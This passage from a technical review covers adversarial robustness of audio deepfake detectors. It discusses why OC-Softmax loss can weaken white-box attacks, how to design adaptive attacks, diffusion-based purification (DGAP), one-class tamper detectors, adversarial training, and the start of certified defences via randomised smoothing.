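One defence showed the second sign. Its accuracy was 80% under its developers' white-box attack but 67% under perturbations transferred from another model. A better white-box attack cut it to 30%. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, though, that the five signs do not cover every case of hidden gradients, so their absence is not conclusive.

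Adaptive attacks soon became standard in papers on defences, but many were poorly designed. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) studied thirteen later defences, most of which had already been tested with some adaptive attack, and got around all of them using known techniques. The developers had often reused an attack designed for a different defence. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no fixed set of attacks can replace designing one for each defence, because for any given attack someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it.

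### How the OC-Softmax loss can mislead a tester

White-box attacks commonly try to raise the loss on which the model was trained. With OC-Softmax, this can make the detector look stronger than it is. For a spoofed recording with score $s$, the loss changes with the score at the rate

$$\frac{d\ell}{ds}=\alpha\,\operatorname{sigmoid}\bigl(\alpha(s-0.2)\bigr),\qquad \operatorname{sigmoid}(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

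With $\alpha=20$ and a score of −0.5, the loss changes with the score at a rate of only about 0.000017, because training has already pushed this fake well past its margin. The attacker can do better by raising the score itself, which changes at a rate of 1 by definition, or by labelling the fake as bona fide and lowering the resulting loss, which falls at a rate of almost 20 as the score rises.

| Score of the fake | Slope of the loss, labelled spoofed | Slope of the loss, labelled bona fide | Slope of the score |
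|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.000017 | −20.0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.36 | −20.0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 10.0 | −20.0 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 20.0 | −20.0 | 1 |

The flat loss does not weaken attacks that use only the sign of the gradient at each audio sample, such as the fast gradient sign method and the usual form of projected gradient descent. The gradient with respect to the waveform is the slope in the table multiplied by $\nabla_x s(x)$, so a small slope shrinks the gradient without changing its direction. These attacks therefore take the same steps as before, unless the computer rounds the gradient to zero. In 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, if the score has a slope of 0.001 with respect to one audio sample, the loss gradient for that sample would be about 0.000000017, which is too small to store.

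Attacks are much weaker when each step is proportional to the gradient, because the first step is then about 60,000 times shorter than it would be with the score. Tramèr and colleagues found a similar problem in the published test of an image defence, where the code for projected gradient descent did not take the gradient's sign. That attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with the standard classification loss and more than 32% of the time with an objective based on the margin between class scores.

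An attack that weighs the spoof loss against the size of the perturbation, as a Carlini–Wagner attack can, may stall almost immediately. Suppose the score's gradient has a Euclidean norm of 2.5, as in the earlier example, and the balancing constant $c$ is 1. Raising the score from −0.5 to a threshold of 0.55 takes a perturbation with a norm of about 0.42. An attack on the score can reach this, because the size penalty would stop it only at a norm of about 1.25. An attack on the spoof loss stops at about 0.00002. A tester who tried only a few values of $c$ might conclude that no small perturbation works.

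A related problem arises when the attacker adds up gradients from many recordings to make one perturbation meant to work on all of them. A fake with a score of 0.2 gets about 600,000 times the weight of one with a score of −0.5, so the fakes that are hardest to disguise have almost no effect on the perturbation.

Attacks do not use the spoof loss if they copy the embedding of a real recording, rely only on the detector's decisions, or transfer from another network. Kassis and Hengartner computed their perturbations on an LCNN, so the spoof loss did not affect their transfer results for OC-Softmax.

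The closest experimental parallel is an image classification defence, one of the thirteen, that trains a network to place each class around its own fixed centre and assigns an image to the nearest centre. It cannot reject an input, so it is not a one-class detector. Standard attacks on its classification loss left its accuracy at 24% on CIFAR-10. When Tramèr and colleagues instead minimised the distance to each centre in turn, changing each pixel by at most about 8 of 255 brightness levels, accuracy fell below 0.5%.

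### What a sound test needs

Anyone testing a one-class speech detector should attack its score directly. If the detector has several centres, the tester should also run a separate attack towards each one and keep the best result. Suppose a fake has a cosine similarity of 0.35 to one centre and 0.30 to another. An attack on the nearest-centre score starts towards the first, even if the network makes the second easier to reach. SAMO has 20 speaker centres, so testing it this way takes 20 attacks per fake. Tramèr and colleagues used this approach on an image defence with one detector per class. The original attack raised whichever wrong class had the highest score and left accuracy at 55%, while attacking each class in turn cut it to 37%.

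The attacker also has to compute the gradient back to the waveform, through the cepstral features or the self-supervised encoder. One image defence compressed its inputs with a frequency transform and appeared robust to attacks computed without that step. Once the attack included the transform, it needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as for an undefended classifier. Cepstral features use the logarithm of the sound's energy, and a logarithm's slope becomes very steep near zero, so near-silent passages could produce unstable gradients.

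The tester should vary the budget and the number of steps until the results stop changing. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a group of image classifiers with a reported accuracy of 48% under attack:

| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original test, 10 steps | 48% |
| Step size tripled | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different type of attack on the remaining images | 5% |
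| That attack repeated | 0% |

A tester who runs several attacks should count a recording as vulnerable if any of them succeeds, because two attacks that each fool the detector on half the fakes could together fool it on all of them.

The tester must fix the threshold before the attack. Suppose all real speech scores above 0.60, the threshold is 0.55, and an attack raises every fake to 0.56. The deployed detector accepts every fake, yet the equal error rate (EER) is 0% because a threshold of 0.58 would separate the two groups perfectly. The tester should therefore report the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates at the original threshold, after passing both real and fake recordings through the defence.

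### Purifying recordings before detection

Purification tries to remove a perturbation before the recording reaches the detector. It doesn't require retraining the detector, but it has performed poorly under adaptive attack. PixelDefend, an early version for images, uses a generative model to replace an image with a similar, more probable one. Its developers reported 46% accuracy under attack, and Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 9%.

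Newer methods use a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic data by removing the noise gradually. To purify an input $x_0$, the defender first adds random noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

and the model then removes it. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level $t$ rises, so less of the input survives. Enough noise drowns out the perturbation, but it can also drown out the faint traces of synthesis that the detector needs.

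Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, try to avoid this trade-off by purifying strongly only when a recording looks suspicious. Their method, DGAP, first purifies a copy of the recording lightly and measures how far the detector's score falls:

$$d(v)=s(v)-s(\hat v).$$

Here $v$ is the recording and $\hat v$ the lightly purified copy. The idea is that adversarial perturbations are fragile, so light purification should lower the score of an attacked fake much more than that of an ordinary recording. If the gap between the two scores exceeds a threshold set on unattacked recordings, DGAP purifies the original strongly and scores the result. Otherwise it passes the recording to the detector unchanged.

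Kayhan and Yan tested DGAP on three two-class detectors, using 600 real recordings and 600 fakes from the ASVspoof 2019 evaluation set. They used three white-box attacks: projected gradient descent with a perturbation limit of 0.005 per sample, the same method with a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean norm, and a Carlini–Wagner attack. None of the attacks was adapted to DGAP. The table gives EERs in per cent. Those for attacked fakes are averages over the three attacks.

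| Detector | Unattacked, no defence | Attacked, no defence | Unattacked, DGAP | Attacked, DGAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 1.17 | 52.61 | 1.83 | 3.78 |
| RawGAT-ST | 1.25 | 22.74 | 1.67 | 3.51 |
| Res-TSSDNet | 2.17 | 48.68 | 2.83 | 18.82 |

Of the ten defences compared, DGAP had the lowest sum of EERs with and without attack on all three detectors. However, Kayhan and Yan had chosen its settings using the same three types of attack on other recordings.

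The EERs also understate how well the attacks worked before any defence. The Carlini–Wagner attack got 97.9% of the fakes past RawGAT-ST at its original threshold, yet the EER was 20.70%. Many of these fakes evidently scored below most real speech, so a stricter threshold chosen afterwards would have caught them.

In the adaptive test, the attacker tried to raise the final score after the whole DGAP process. At each of 20 steps, the attack averaged gradients over eight random runs and treated the defence as if it had a slope of 1. The test used AASIST and RawGAT-ST, with 120 real and 120 fake recordings. For each of the other defences, the attack went through that defence's own processing.

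| Defence | AASIST, attacked EER | AASIST, sum with unattacked EER | RawGAT-ST, attacked EER | RawGAT-ST, sum with unattacked EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.17 | 64.17 | 23.33 | 24.17 |
| Quantisation | 16.67 | 20.00 | 20.00 | 20.83 |
| Band-pass filter | 23.33 | 25.00 | 14.17 | 15.83 |
| Same diffusion model, one strength for all | 26.67 | 29.17 | 14.17 | 18.33 |
| DGAP | 25.00 | 25.00 | 13.33 | 14.17 |

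On AASIST, the sum for DGAP rose from 5.61% to 25.00%. Quantisation, which rounds the samples, did better, with a sum of 20.00%. The 5.61% is an average over three attacks and the 25.00% comes from one, but the comparison is similar for that attack alone. Under projected gradient descent with a limit of 0.005 per sample, the attacked EER rose from 4.25% to 25.00% with DGAP and from 4.08% to 16.67% with quantisation.

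The attack succeeded mainly by evading the first check. DGAP flagged 93.0% of the attacked fakes on AASIST in the ordinary test but only 33.3% in the adaptive one. The attack kept the score gap just below the threshold, so most of the perturbed fakes went to the detector without purification.

The sample is too small to rank the defences firmly. An EER of 25.00% corresponds to 30 of 120 recordings and has a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points, which is about the difference between DGAP and quantisation. On RawGAT-ST, DGAP's EER under attack was better than the band-pass filter's by a single recording. The attack on RawGAT-ST was also weak, with an EER of only 23.33% without a defence. Kayhan and Yan used 100 steps against this detector in the ordinary test but only 20 here.

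A stronger attack might do more damage to DGAP than to quantisation. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, a 2026 study of image purifiers, explains that treating a defence as having a slope of 1 suits filters and compression, which change the input little, but not diffusion models, which change even clean inputs substantially. The approximation is exact for recordings that DGAP leaves alone, but poor for those it purifies. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), attacks that computed gradients through the whole defence succeeded more often than attacks that used this approximation, and they reduced one image purifier's accuracy to 0%. *ADBM* (2024) shows that computing these full gradients is feasible for diffusion models on small images, by recomputing intermediate results to save memory.

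The adaptive attack on DGAP could also use a better objective. One of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues defeated resembles DGAP's first check, which flags an image if added noise changes the class scores too much. Its developers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks, and averaging over the noise had not helped attackers much. The defence could detect ordinary attacks because they produced unusually high confidence or stopped too close to the decision boundary. When the attack instead copied the class scores of an ordinary image from another class and averaged over the noise, the defence detected none of the altered images. The adaptive attack on DGAP maximised the score, so it did not test this approach.

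Kayhan and Yan acknowledge that more steps or more random runs could weaken their results further, and suggest randomly varying the strength of the first purification. An attacker could average over that randomness too. Running time limits both the testing and the use of DGAP. On one graphics processor with AASIST, an ordinary recording took 8 seconds on average and an attacked one took 45.

The results of an adaptive attack are hard to interpret when it also has a larger perturbation budget than the ordinary attack. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026) tests an audio deepfake detector trained with perturbations confined to 4–8 kHz. The detector's EER was 3.81% under ordinary projected gradient descent and 7.93% under an attack designed with knowledge of that restriction. But the adaptive attack had a budget of 0.005 per sample instead of 0.002. The baseline's EER also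 roughly doubled, from 11.42% to 22.10%, so the larger budget may explain most of the increase.

### One-class models that look for perturbations

A one-class model trained only on unaltered speech can also serve as a second check for tampering. In *AdvSV*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this on recordings made to fool speaker verification. Some recordings were given to the system as files, and others were played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a phone's microphone.

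The results show that a detector can appear to find perturbations when it has mostly learned to recognise replay, meaning speech played through a loudspeaker and recorded with a microphone. When the audio was supplied as files, without replay, the one-class model's EER was 66.73% for perturbations computed on one network and 69.83% for those computed on several, both worse than guessing. The EERs fell to 3.49% and 3.20% when the attacks were replayed but the real speech was not, and rose to 33.53% and 34.61% when both were replayed.

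AdvSV 2.0, the larger data set that Wang, Lei and colleagues released in 2025, has about 630,000 attack recordings, of which only about 45,000 were not replayed. Their one-class detector, CODA-OCC, had an EER of 11.2% on this data set. The real speech in the test came from ordinary speech collections and did not go through the same replay process. The reported results do not separate replayed attacks from those that were not replayed, which make up at most about 8% of the attacks in the test. The EER therefore does not show how well CODA-OCC detects the perturbations themselves.

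CODA-OCC builds on a simpler one-class model that encloses real speech in a sphere and flags recordings outside it. That model wrongly flagged 8.0% of real audiobook recordings, the kind of speech it was trained on, but 65.7% of real recordings from YouTube, which are noisier. CODA-OCC uses a separate sphere for each of several layers of a wav2vec 2.0 encoder and is trained to treat the two kinds of real speech alike. This reduced the false alarm rates to 2.6% for audiobooks and 19.9% for YouTube. A single threshold still produces very different error rates for the two sources, so the overall EER could be misleading for either.

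Neither study tested its one-class model adaptively, since the attacks targeted only speaker verification. An attacker who knew about a spherical one-class detector would look for a perturbation that meets three conditions at once:

$$f(x_e,x+\delta)\ge\tau,\qquad \|g(x+\delta)-c\|_2\le R,\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon.$$

The first condition requires the recording to pass as the speaker in the enrolled recording $x_e$. The second keeps its embedding $g(x+\delta)$ inside the sphere with centre $c$ and radius $R$. The third is the usual perturbation budget. CODA-OCC's additional spheres might add conditions, but an attacker with the weights could compute gradients for those too.

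A second check does not necessarily force an attacker to use a much larger perturbation. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a speech recognition system protected by a detector that compared the transcript of part of a recording with the matching part of the full transcript. Fooling the recogniser alone took a median change of 41 steps of 16-bit audio per sample, and fooling both took 46. The detector's developers had reported that some attacks failed even with no limit on the perturbation, which is a warning sign of a poor attack. That detector was not a one-class model, and no one has measured how much larger a perturbation CODA-OCC would require.

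## Adversarial training for one-class and embedding detectors

Purification leaves the detector unchanged. Adversarial training changes the detector itself, by training it on perturbations that fool its current weights. With $\theta$ for the weights, $y$ for the label of a recording $x$ and $\ell$ for the loss, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta;\,x+\delta,\,y)\Bigr].$$

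The inner maximum is the loss under the worst perturbation within the budget. The outer minimum looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average. Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it, usually with projected gradient descent. One training step goes in this order:

1. Take a batch of labelled recordings and hold the weights fixed.
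2. For each recording, run the attack for several steps to raise the loss.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed recordings, keeping their original labels. Many versions add the loss on the unaltered recordings.
4. Hold the perturbations fixed and change the weights to lower this loss.
5. Discard the perturbations and take the next batch.

Each update to the detector changes which perturbations fool it, so the next batch needs new ones. With ten gradient steps in the inner search, a training step takes eleven forward and backward passes instead of one.

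### The objective for OC-Softmax

Zhang and colleagues trained OC-Softmax on unaltered speech. The adversarial version here is a derivation from their loss, not a published method.

Under this loss, the worst perturbation is the one that lowers the score of a real recording most, or raises the score of a fake most:

$$s^-(x)=\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}s(x+\delta),\qquad s^+(x)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}s(x+\delta).$$

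Putting these scores into the OC-Softmax loss gives

$$\ell_i^{\text{adv}}=\begin{cases}\ln\bigl(1+\exp[\alpha(m_0-s^-(x_i))]\bigr) & \text{for bona fide speech,}\\ \ln\bigl(1+\exp[\alpha(s^+(x_i)-m_1)]\bigr) & \text{for spoofed speech.}\end{cases}$$

For example, a real recording with a score of 0.95 has an ordinary loss of about 0.3, and a fake with a score of 0.10 has a loss of about 0.1. If the inner step lowers the real recording's score to 0.60 and raises the fake's to 0.50, both losses rise to about 6. The outer step then changes the weights to push the perturbed real recording's score back above 0.9 and the perturbed fake's back below 0.2. If training succeeded completely, no perturbation within the budget could raise a training fake's score above a threshold of 0.55.

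For small budgets, $s^+(x)$ is roughly $s(x)+\varepsilon\|\nabla_x s(x)\|_1$, so this loss depends on the slope of the score, which ordinary OC-Softmax does not constrain. Training can lower the loss either by moving a fake's embedding away from the centre or by flattening the score around the fake. The inner step should follow the gradient of the score rather than that of the spoof loss, because the spoof loss has a flat region that could lead to weak perturbations and therefore weak training.

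The two margins can also conflict. Suppose a resynthesised copy differs from the original recording by a Euclidean norm of 1.26. With a budget of 0.63, the audio halfway between them is a permitted perturbation of both, so the loss would require it to score both above 0.9 and below 0.2. Fakes that are very close to the original recordings therefore limit the budget a detector can be trained for.

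### Which class to perturb

Attackers perturb fakes to get them accepted, but a one-class detector is trained only on real data, so its adversarial training can only perturb real examples. Lo and colleagues tested this kind of training on image autoencoders, which flag images they reconstruct badly. They trained the autoencoders on perturbed normal images. At test time, they perturbed normal images, anomalies or both, with the same perturbation budget as in training. The table gives the average AUROC on handwritten digits, in per cent.

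| Perturbed at test time | No defence | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with PrincipaLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.4 | 96.1 | 97.3 |
| Normal images | 16.7 | 74.5 | 90.5 |
| Anomalies | 93.9 | 75.3 | 88.1 |
| Both | 5.1 | 35.7 | 70.6 |

Adversarial training helped greatly when the attack included normal images, but it made the detector worse when the attack perturbed only anomalies. Lo and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to perturbed normal images. An autoencoder that has learned to reconstruct those images may also reconstruct some anomalies too well. In speech, perturbing only anomalies (the third row) corresponds to disguising a fake, so a defender who trains with perturbations of only bona fide speech might reduce false alarms but miss more fakes.

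Their PrincipaLS method, which restricts the compressed image to a few learned patterns, recovered most of this loss. They also designed two attacks specifically for PrincipaLS, and neither did better than the ordinary attack. But both only added a term to the ordinary attack's objective, so a better attack may still exist.

Perturbing only the fakes has a different risk, which is that the network can learn to treat the perturbation as a sign of forgery, much as Müller and Debus's detector did with a watermark. It would then catch perturbed fakes in a test but might reject real speech with similar noise. OC-Softmax trains on real and fake speech, so perturbing both kinds can avoid both problems.

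A developer without spoofed recordings can also make substitutes. *RODEO* (2025), a later method for images, finds words close in meaning to the normal class's label and uses them with normal images to generate outliers that resemble normal data. It improved AUROC by up to 50% over earlier methods in tests that included AutoAttack and 1,000-step projected gradient descent. Speech has no obvious equivalent of these words, but real recordings passed through a vocoder could serve a similar purpose.

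Astrid, Ghorbel and Aouada (2024), in *Targeted Augmented Data for Audio Deepfake Detection*, made substitute fakes from the training recordings. They altered the recordings by one gradient step to move the detector's output towards an even split between "real" and "fake", then labelled the results fake. On the 2019 evaluation set, this lowered RawNet2's EER from 3.79% to 1.98% and AASIST's from 1.90% to 1.39%. Plain noise labelled as fake did almost as well with RawNet2, at 2.33%. Both detectors also trained on ordinary fakes, and Astrid and colleagues did not test them under attack.

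This method labels perturbed real speech as fake, whereas adversarial training labels slightly perturbed real speech as real. The two are compatible only if the perturbations differ in size. Astrid and colleagues used changes of 0.01 to 0.7 per sample and found that keeping them all at or below 0.1 could harm detection, because the altered recordings were too similar to real ones. A defender could in principle label real recordings with changes up to 0.002 as real and those with much larger changes as fake.

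### Moving centres and collapsing embeddings

The inner step holds the centre fixed, but in the outer step of OC-Softmax, perturbed recordings from both classes affect where it moves. With adaptive centroid shift, perturbed bona fide speech could still pull the average away from unaltered speech. Suppose the inner step turns every bona fide embedding by 50 degrees in the same direction. The average of equal numbers of unaltered and perturbed embeddings then lies 25 degrees from unaltered speech, which scores 0.91, just above its margin. Perturbations in many directions would mostly cancel out. Averaging only the unaltered recordings avoids the problem.

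Several centres increase the computation in the inner step, since a thorough search against SAMO would need 20 attacks on each fake every time it comes up in training.

A more serious risk is collapse, in which the detector gives every input the same embedding. A detector trained only to bring real speech close to a centre can reach zero loss by placing every input exactly at that centre. Perturbations then have no effect on its output, but it can't distinguish fake speech from real. Adversarial training increases the advantage of collapse, because perturbations raise the loss of any network whose embeddings depend on the input but leave a collapsed network's loss at zero.

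Spoofed examples only partly discourage collapse in OC-Softmax, because fakes outnumber real recordings by about nine to one in the 2019 training set. A network that ignored its input and gave every recording a score of 0.10 would have an average loss of only about 1.7. If the inner step can push the average loss of a working detector above that, the network that ignores its input has the lower loss. Giving both classes equal weight raises the lowest loss such a network can reach to about 7. Developers can also start from a detector already trained on unaltered speech.

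Too much compression also hurts detection, even when it stops short of collapse. When PrincipaLS kept only one pattern across the image, its AUROC on digits was 93.7% without an attack and 54.9% under attack. With eight patterns, it rose to 97.3% without an attack and 70.6% under attack. With twelve, it was still 97.3% without an attack but fell to 66.7% under attack.

Real speech also varies much more than images of one digit. Adversarial training requires the network to score every real recording above 0.9, however unusual the voice, room or microphone, along with everything within the budget around it. The network must also score everything within the budget around each fake below 0.2. Real speech that is missing from the training set may fall into one of these regions around the fakes, and the detector would then reject it.

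Lo and colleagues found some evidence that adversarial training helps less when the normal class is more varied. In the only pair of digits they tried, with 0 and 2 together as normal, it raised the AUROC under attack only from 5.1% to 5.2%. PrincipaLS raised it to 41.2%, still worse than guessing. On MVTec-AD, a set of photographs of industrial products with and without defects, adversarial training raised the attacked AUROC only from 3.2% to 5.3%, even though the attack could change each pixel by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels. Fake speech is probably more like those defects than like a different digit, because the signs of forgery are often faint compared with the ordinary variation between recordings.

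### Training the embedding itself

Hardening a detector built on a frozen encoder requires hardening the encoder too. If a perturbation gives a fake the same encoder output as a real recording, the later layers receive identical input for both and must score them the same, however those layers are retrained. In image tests by Mirzaei and colleagues, an adversarially trained encoder kept nearest-neighbour scoring above 50% under attack.

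Khan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Deepfake Detection via Adversarial Feature Similarity Learning*, trained embeddings of face videos in a way that suits cosine scoring. Their loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}+\bigl(1-\cos[f(x),f(x+\delta)]\bigr)+0.1\,\cos[f(x_{\text{real}}),f(x_{\text{fake}})].$$

The first part is an ordinary classification loss on unaltered videos. The second keeps a video's embedding pointing in the same direction after a perturbation, and the third pushes real and fake embeddings apart. A network that gave every video the same embedding would satisfy the second part perfectly, so the other two are needed to prevent this. CLAD similarly keeps embeddings stable, but under ordinary edits instead of computed perturbations.

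They trained with five steps of projected gradient descent and tested with ten, on a type of video manipulation left out of training. They also used other kinds of attack, including one that imitates the statistics of real videos. The table gives average AUC (also called AUROC) in per cent. TRADES is an established variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's responses to unaltered and perturbed inputs.

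| Training | Unattacked | Projected gradient descent | Statistical attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Standard adversarial training | 78.4 | 73.5 | 63.6 |
| TRADES | 84.0 | 76.7 | 67.2 |
| Similarity of embeddings | 89.8 | 80.7 | 73.9 |

Standard adversarial training lowered performance on unattacked videos by 13 percentage points, and the similarity loss avoided most of that drop. Protection against the statistical attack was weaker but still present. The similarity loss may be the most promising basis for a one-class version because, like OC-Softmax, it scores directions by cosine. However, it still uses fake examples and a two-class decision, and it has not been shown to work on speech.

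### Tests on speech detectors

None of the speech studies here used a detector described as one-class. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2020) reported an early test in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of ASV*. They trained two networks on unaltered speech, then on speech whose log spectrum they had perturbed with ten steps of projected gradient descent. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

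| Network | Unattacked, before | Unattacked, after | Attacked, before | Attacked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENet | 99.97 | 99.75 | 48.32 | 92.40 |
| VGG | 99.99 | 99.99 | 37.06 | 98.60 |

These results are probably too favourable. The test used the 2019 development set, whose fakes come from the same generators as the training fakes. The attack was also the same type as in training, and its budget was no larger. Wu, Liu and colleagues do not say whether they recomputed the perturbations for the retrained networks. If they reused those made for the original networks, the test measured only resistance to transferred perturbations. Adding a Gaussian filter to the retrained networks lowered their accuracy under attack to 83.72% and 87.22%, so combining two defences can be worse than using one.

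Kawa, Plata and Syga (2022), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Audio DeepFake Detection*, used fakes from more than 100 generation methods and perturbed the waveform directly. They set the weakest version of each attack so that ten listeners could not notice the distortion, and added two stronger settings. Their "adaptive" training changes how often each attack is used, which is different from testing a detector with an adaptive attack. For each recording, the training either picks an attack or leaves the recording unaltered, and it raises the probability of options with a high recent loss. Each option has a fixed minimum probability so that no single one dominates. Training from scratch had trouble converging, so they started from an LCNN already trained on unaltered speech.

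They tested the LCNN with white-box attacks and with perturbations transferred from two other networks, the similarly small SpecRNet and the much larger RawNet3. The table gives EERs in per cent, averaged over the attacks in each row.

| Test recordings | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unattacked | 2.27 | 8.82 |
| White-box attacks | 78.70 | 12.47 |
| Transferred from SpecRNet | 20.01 | 13.11 |
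| Transferred from RawNet3 | 5.66 | 9.55 |

Adversarial training greatly reduced the damage from white-box attacks, but it nearly quadrupled the error on unattacked speech. The retrained detector did worse than the original against perturbations from RawNet3. Those perturbations had never been very effective, so the higher error on unattacked speech outweighed the added protection. The white-box tests used the same three families of attack as the training, with no adaptive attack or larger budget.

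Schäfer and Ludwig (2025), in *When Voices Deceive*, applied adaptive adversarial training to a wider range of detectors: LCNN, SpecRNet, RawNet3 and a combination of wav2vec 2.0 and AASIST. They attacked the detectors with two gradient methods, with Malafide filters and with a version of Malafide that changes the filter length according to how well the attack is working but was not designed around the defence. Training "partially" improved the detectors while keeping their performance on the original data. They do not say in their summary whether any attack exceeded the training budget.

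An EER does not show which kind of error an attack causes. Malafide made LCNN and SpecRNet accept fakes, but it made RawNet3 and the wav2vec-based detector reject real speech while still catching the fakes. LCNN and SpecRNet therefore mainly need training on perturbed fakes, while the other two need training on filtered real speech that keeps its bona fide label.

*SHIELD* (Uddin, Khan and colleagues, 2025) trained on fakes altered by a generative network instead of using the min–max objective. Its defence includes a second generator, which produces a new version of every incoming recording, and an embedding network takes the original and the new version together as input. A real recording should differ noticeably from its generated version, while an attacked fake should differ less because it already carries similar generator traces. A triplet loss brings embeddings from the same class together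 and separates them from those of the other class.

With different generators for attack and defence, SHIELD's average accuracy was 98.78% on the 2019 data and 98.62% on In-the-Wild. The attack generators had been trained to fool other detectors, not SHIELD, so the test was not adaptive. The attack also had no fixed budget. The reported results cover real speech and attacked fakes, but not SHIELD's error on ordinary fakes. Uddin and colleagues also set the triplet margin to zero, so a network that gave every recording the same embedding would have zero triplet loss. Their plots show separate clusters, so this collapse did not happen here, but the loss does not prevent it.

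In this group, only *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* tests an adversarially trained speech detector against an adaptive attack. The detector uses Whisper, a speech recognition network, with a frozen encoder. Its training adds the loss on perturbed speech to the loss on unaltered speech, and confines the perturbations to 4–8 kHz because vocoder traces tend to be strongest there. The adaptive attack put its whole perturbation below 4 kHz, where the detector had received no adversarial training, and raised the EER to 7.93%, compared with 22.10% for the baseline.

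The attack thus fell outside the trained frequency band, but its budget of 0.005 was half the 0.01 used in training. An attack free to use all frequencies could do at least as much damage, so 7.93% may not be the worst result at that budget. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the baseline lacks a second new component that compresses the encoder's output. On unattacked speech, each component alone lowered the EER from 1.19% to 0.91%.

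### Gains and costs

Adversarial training does not slow detection, whereas the purification method DGAP slows it considerably. Adversarial training also has a better record under adaptive attack, since the two image defences whose results held up in Athalye and colleagues' review both relied on it.

For a larger Whisper model, *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* estimates that five inner steps increased training time by about 115% and ten steps by about 220%. A single step raised the unattacked EER from 0.95% to 1.02%. The EER was 0.87% with five steps and 0.86% with ten, so doubling the steps barely changed it. Lower error under attack would justify the extra computation, but the study does not report how the number of steps affected it.

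The effect of adversarial training on accuracy on unattacked speech varies too much between studies to support a general rule. The EER nearly quadrupled in Kawa and colleagues' test, while the Whisper-based detector improved, possibly in part because its perturbations were limited to high frequencies. When the perturbations covered the whole spectrum, the smaller Whisper model's EER barely changed, from 1.19% to 1.15%, and when they covered only low frequencies, it rose to 1.28%. A bank that screens thousands of genuine callers for each fake one might reasonably reject a defence that quadruples its false alarms.

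Kayhan and Yan object that retraining ties a detector to the attacks it has seen and is impractical when the detector cannot be changed. The evidence partly supports them. Uddin and colleagues tested the defences of Wu, Liu and colleagues and of Kawa and colleagues against their generative attacks on In-the-Wild, and found accuracies of only 53.11% and 60.44%. The comparison favours SHIELD, which had trained on this kind of attack while the older defences had not, but it also shows that training against gradient attacks may give little protection against a learned one. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely tested adversarial training when attacker and defender use different networks and data.

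Training sometimes does protect detectors against changes it did not include. Training on the high-frequency perturbations lowered the smaller Whisper model's EER from 3.57% to 2.44% on recordings with added noise or altered speed and volume. Training on those edits instead raised it to 4.68%, which is surprising because DeePen's detectors improved greatly after similar retraining.

A defender can also apply the min–max idea to ordinary edits. Müller and colleagues retrain Resemble AI's production detector on the failures found by their search software. In *Robust Workflow Generation via Adversarial Learning for Audio Deepfake Detection*, Li, Chen and Wei (2026) let one program choose damaging edits while a language model learned which of several existing detectors to consult. The system averaged 91% accuracy on edited audio, compared with 88% without the adversarial part. In a separate test,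 leaving one type of neural compression out of training lowered average accuracy from 74% to 68%, while leaving out coarser rounding of the samples made no difference. A defender may not know in advance which edits are essential to include in training.

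## What a certified defence could guarantee

When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. A certified defence proves that no perturbation below a stated size can change how the detector classifies a given recording. This size, called the certified radius, is usually measured by the Euclidean norm. The proof covers every attack whose perturbation stays within the radius, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

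A weaker guarantee limits how often randomly drawn changes cause an error. For a spoofed recording $x$, the two guarantees are

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le R}s(x+\delta)\le\tau\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Pr_{\theta}\bigl[s(\phi(x,\theta))>\tau\bigr]\le q .$$

The first guarantee covers every perturbation with a norm up to $R$. In the second, $\phi$ is an edit such as a filter, $\theta$ is its randomly drawn settings, and $q$ is the largest share of draws that can get the fake accepted. An attacker who chooses the settings needs only one combination that gets the fake accepted.

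A detector can do extremely well by the second measure and fail the first. In the earlier example, the score changes by 0.01 per unit of change in each of 64,000 samples. If every sample moves up or down by 0.001 at random, the chance that the score crosses a threshold 0.35 away is less than one in $10^{4000}$, but an attacker who chooses the direction for each sample can shift the score by 0.64.

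### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee of the first kind for almost any detector. The defender makes many copies of a recording, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every sample of each copy, runs the detector on all of them and takes the majority verdict. Let $p$ be the probability that the detector calls a noisy copy fake. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the majority verdict stays "fake" for every perturbation with a norm below

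$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The function $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $a$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse.

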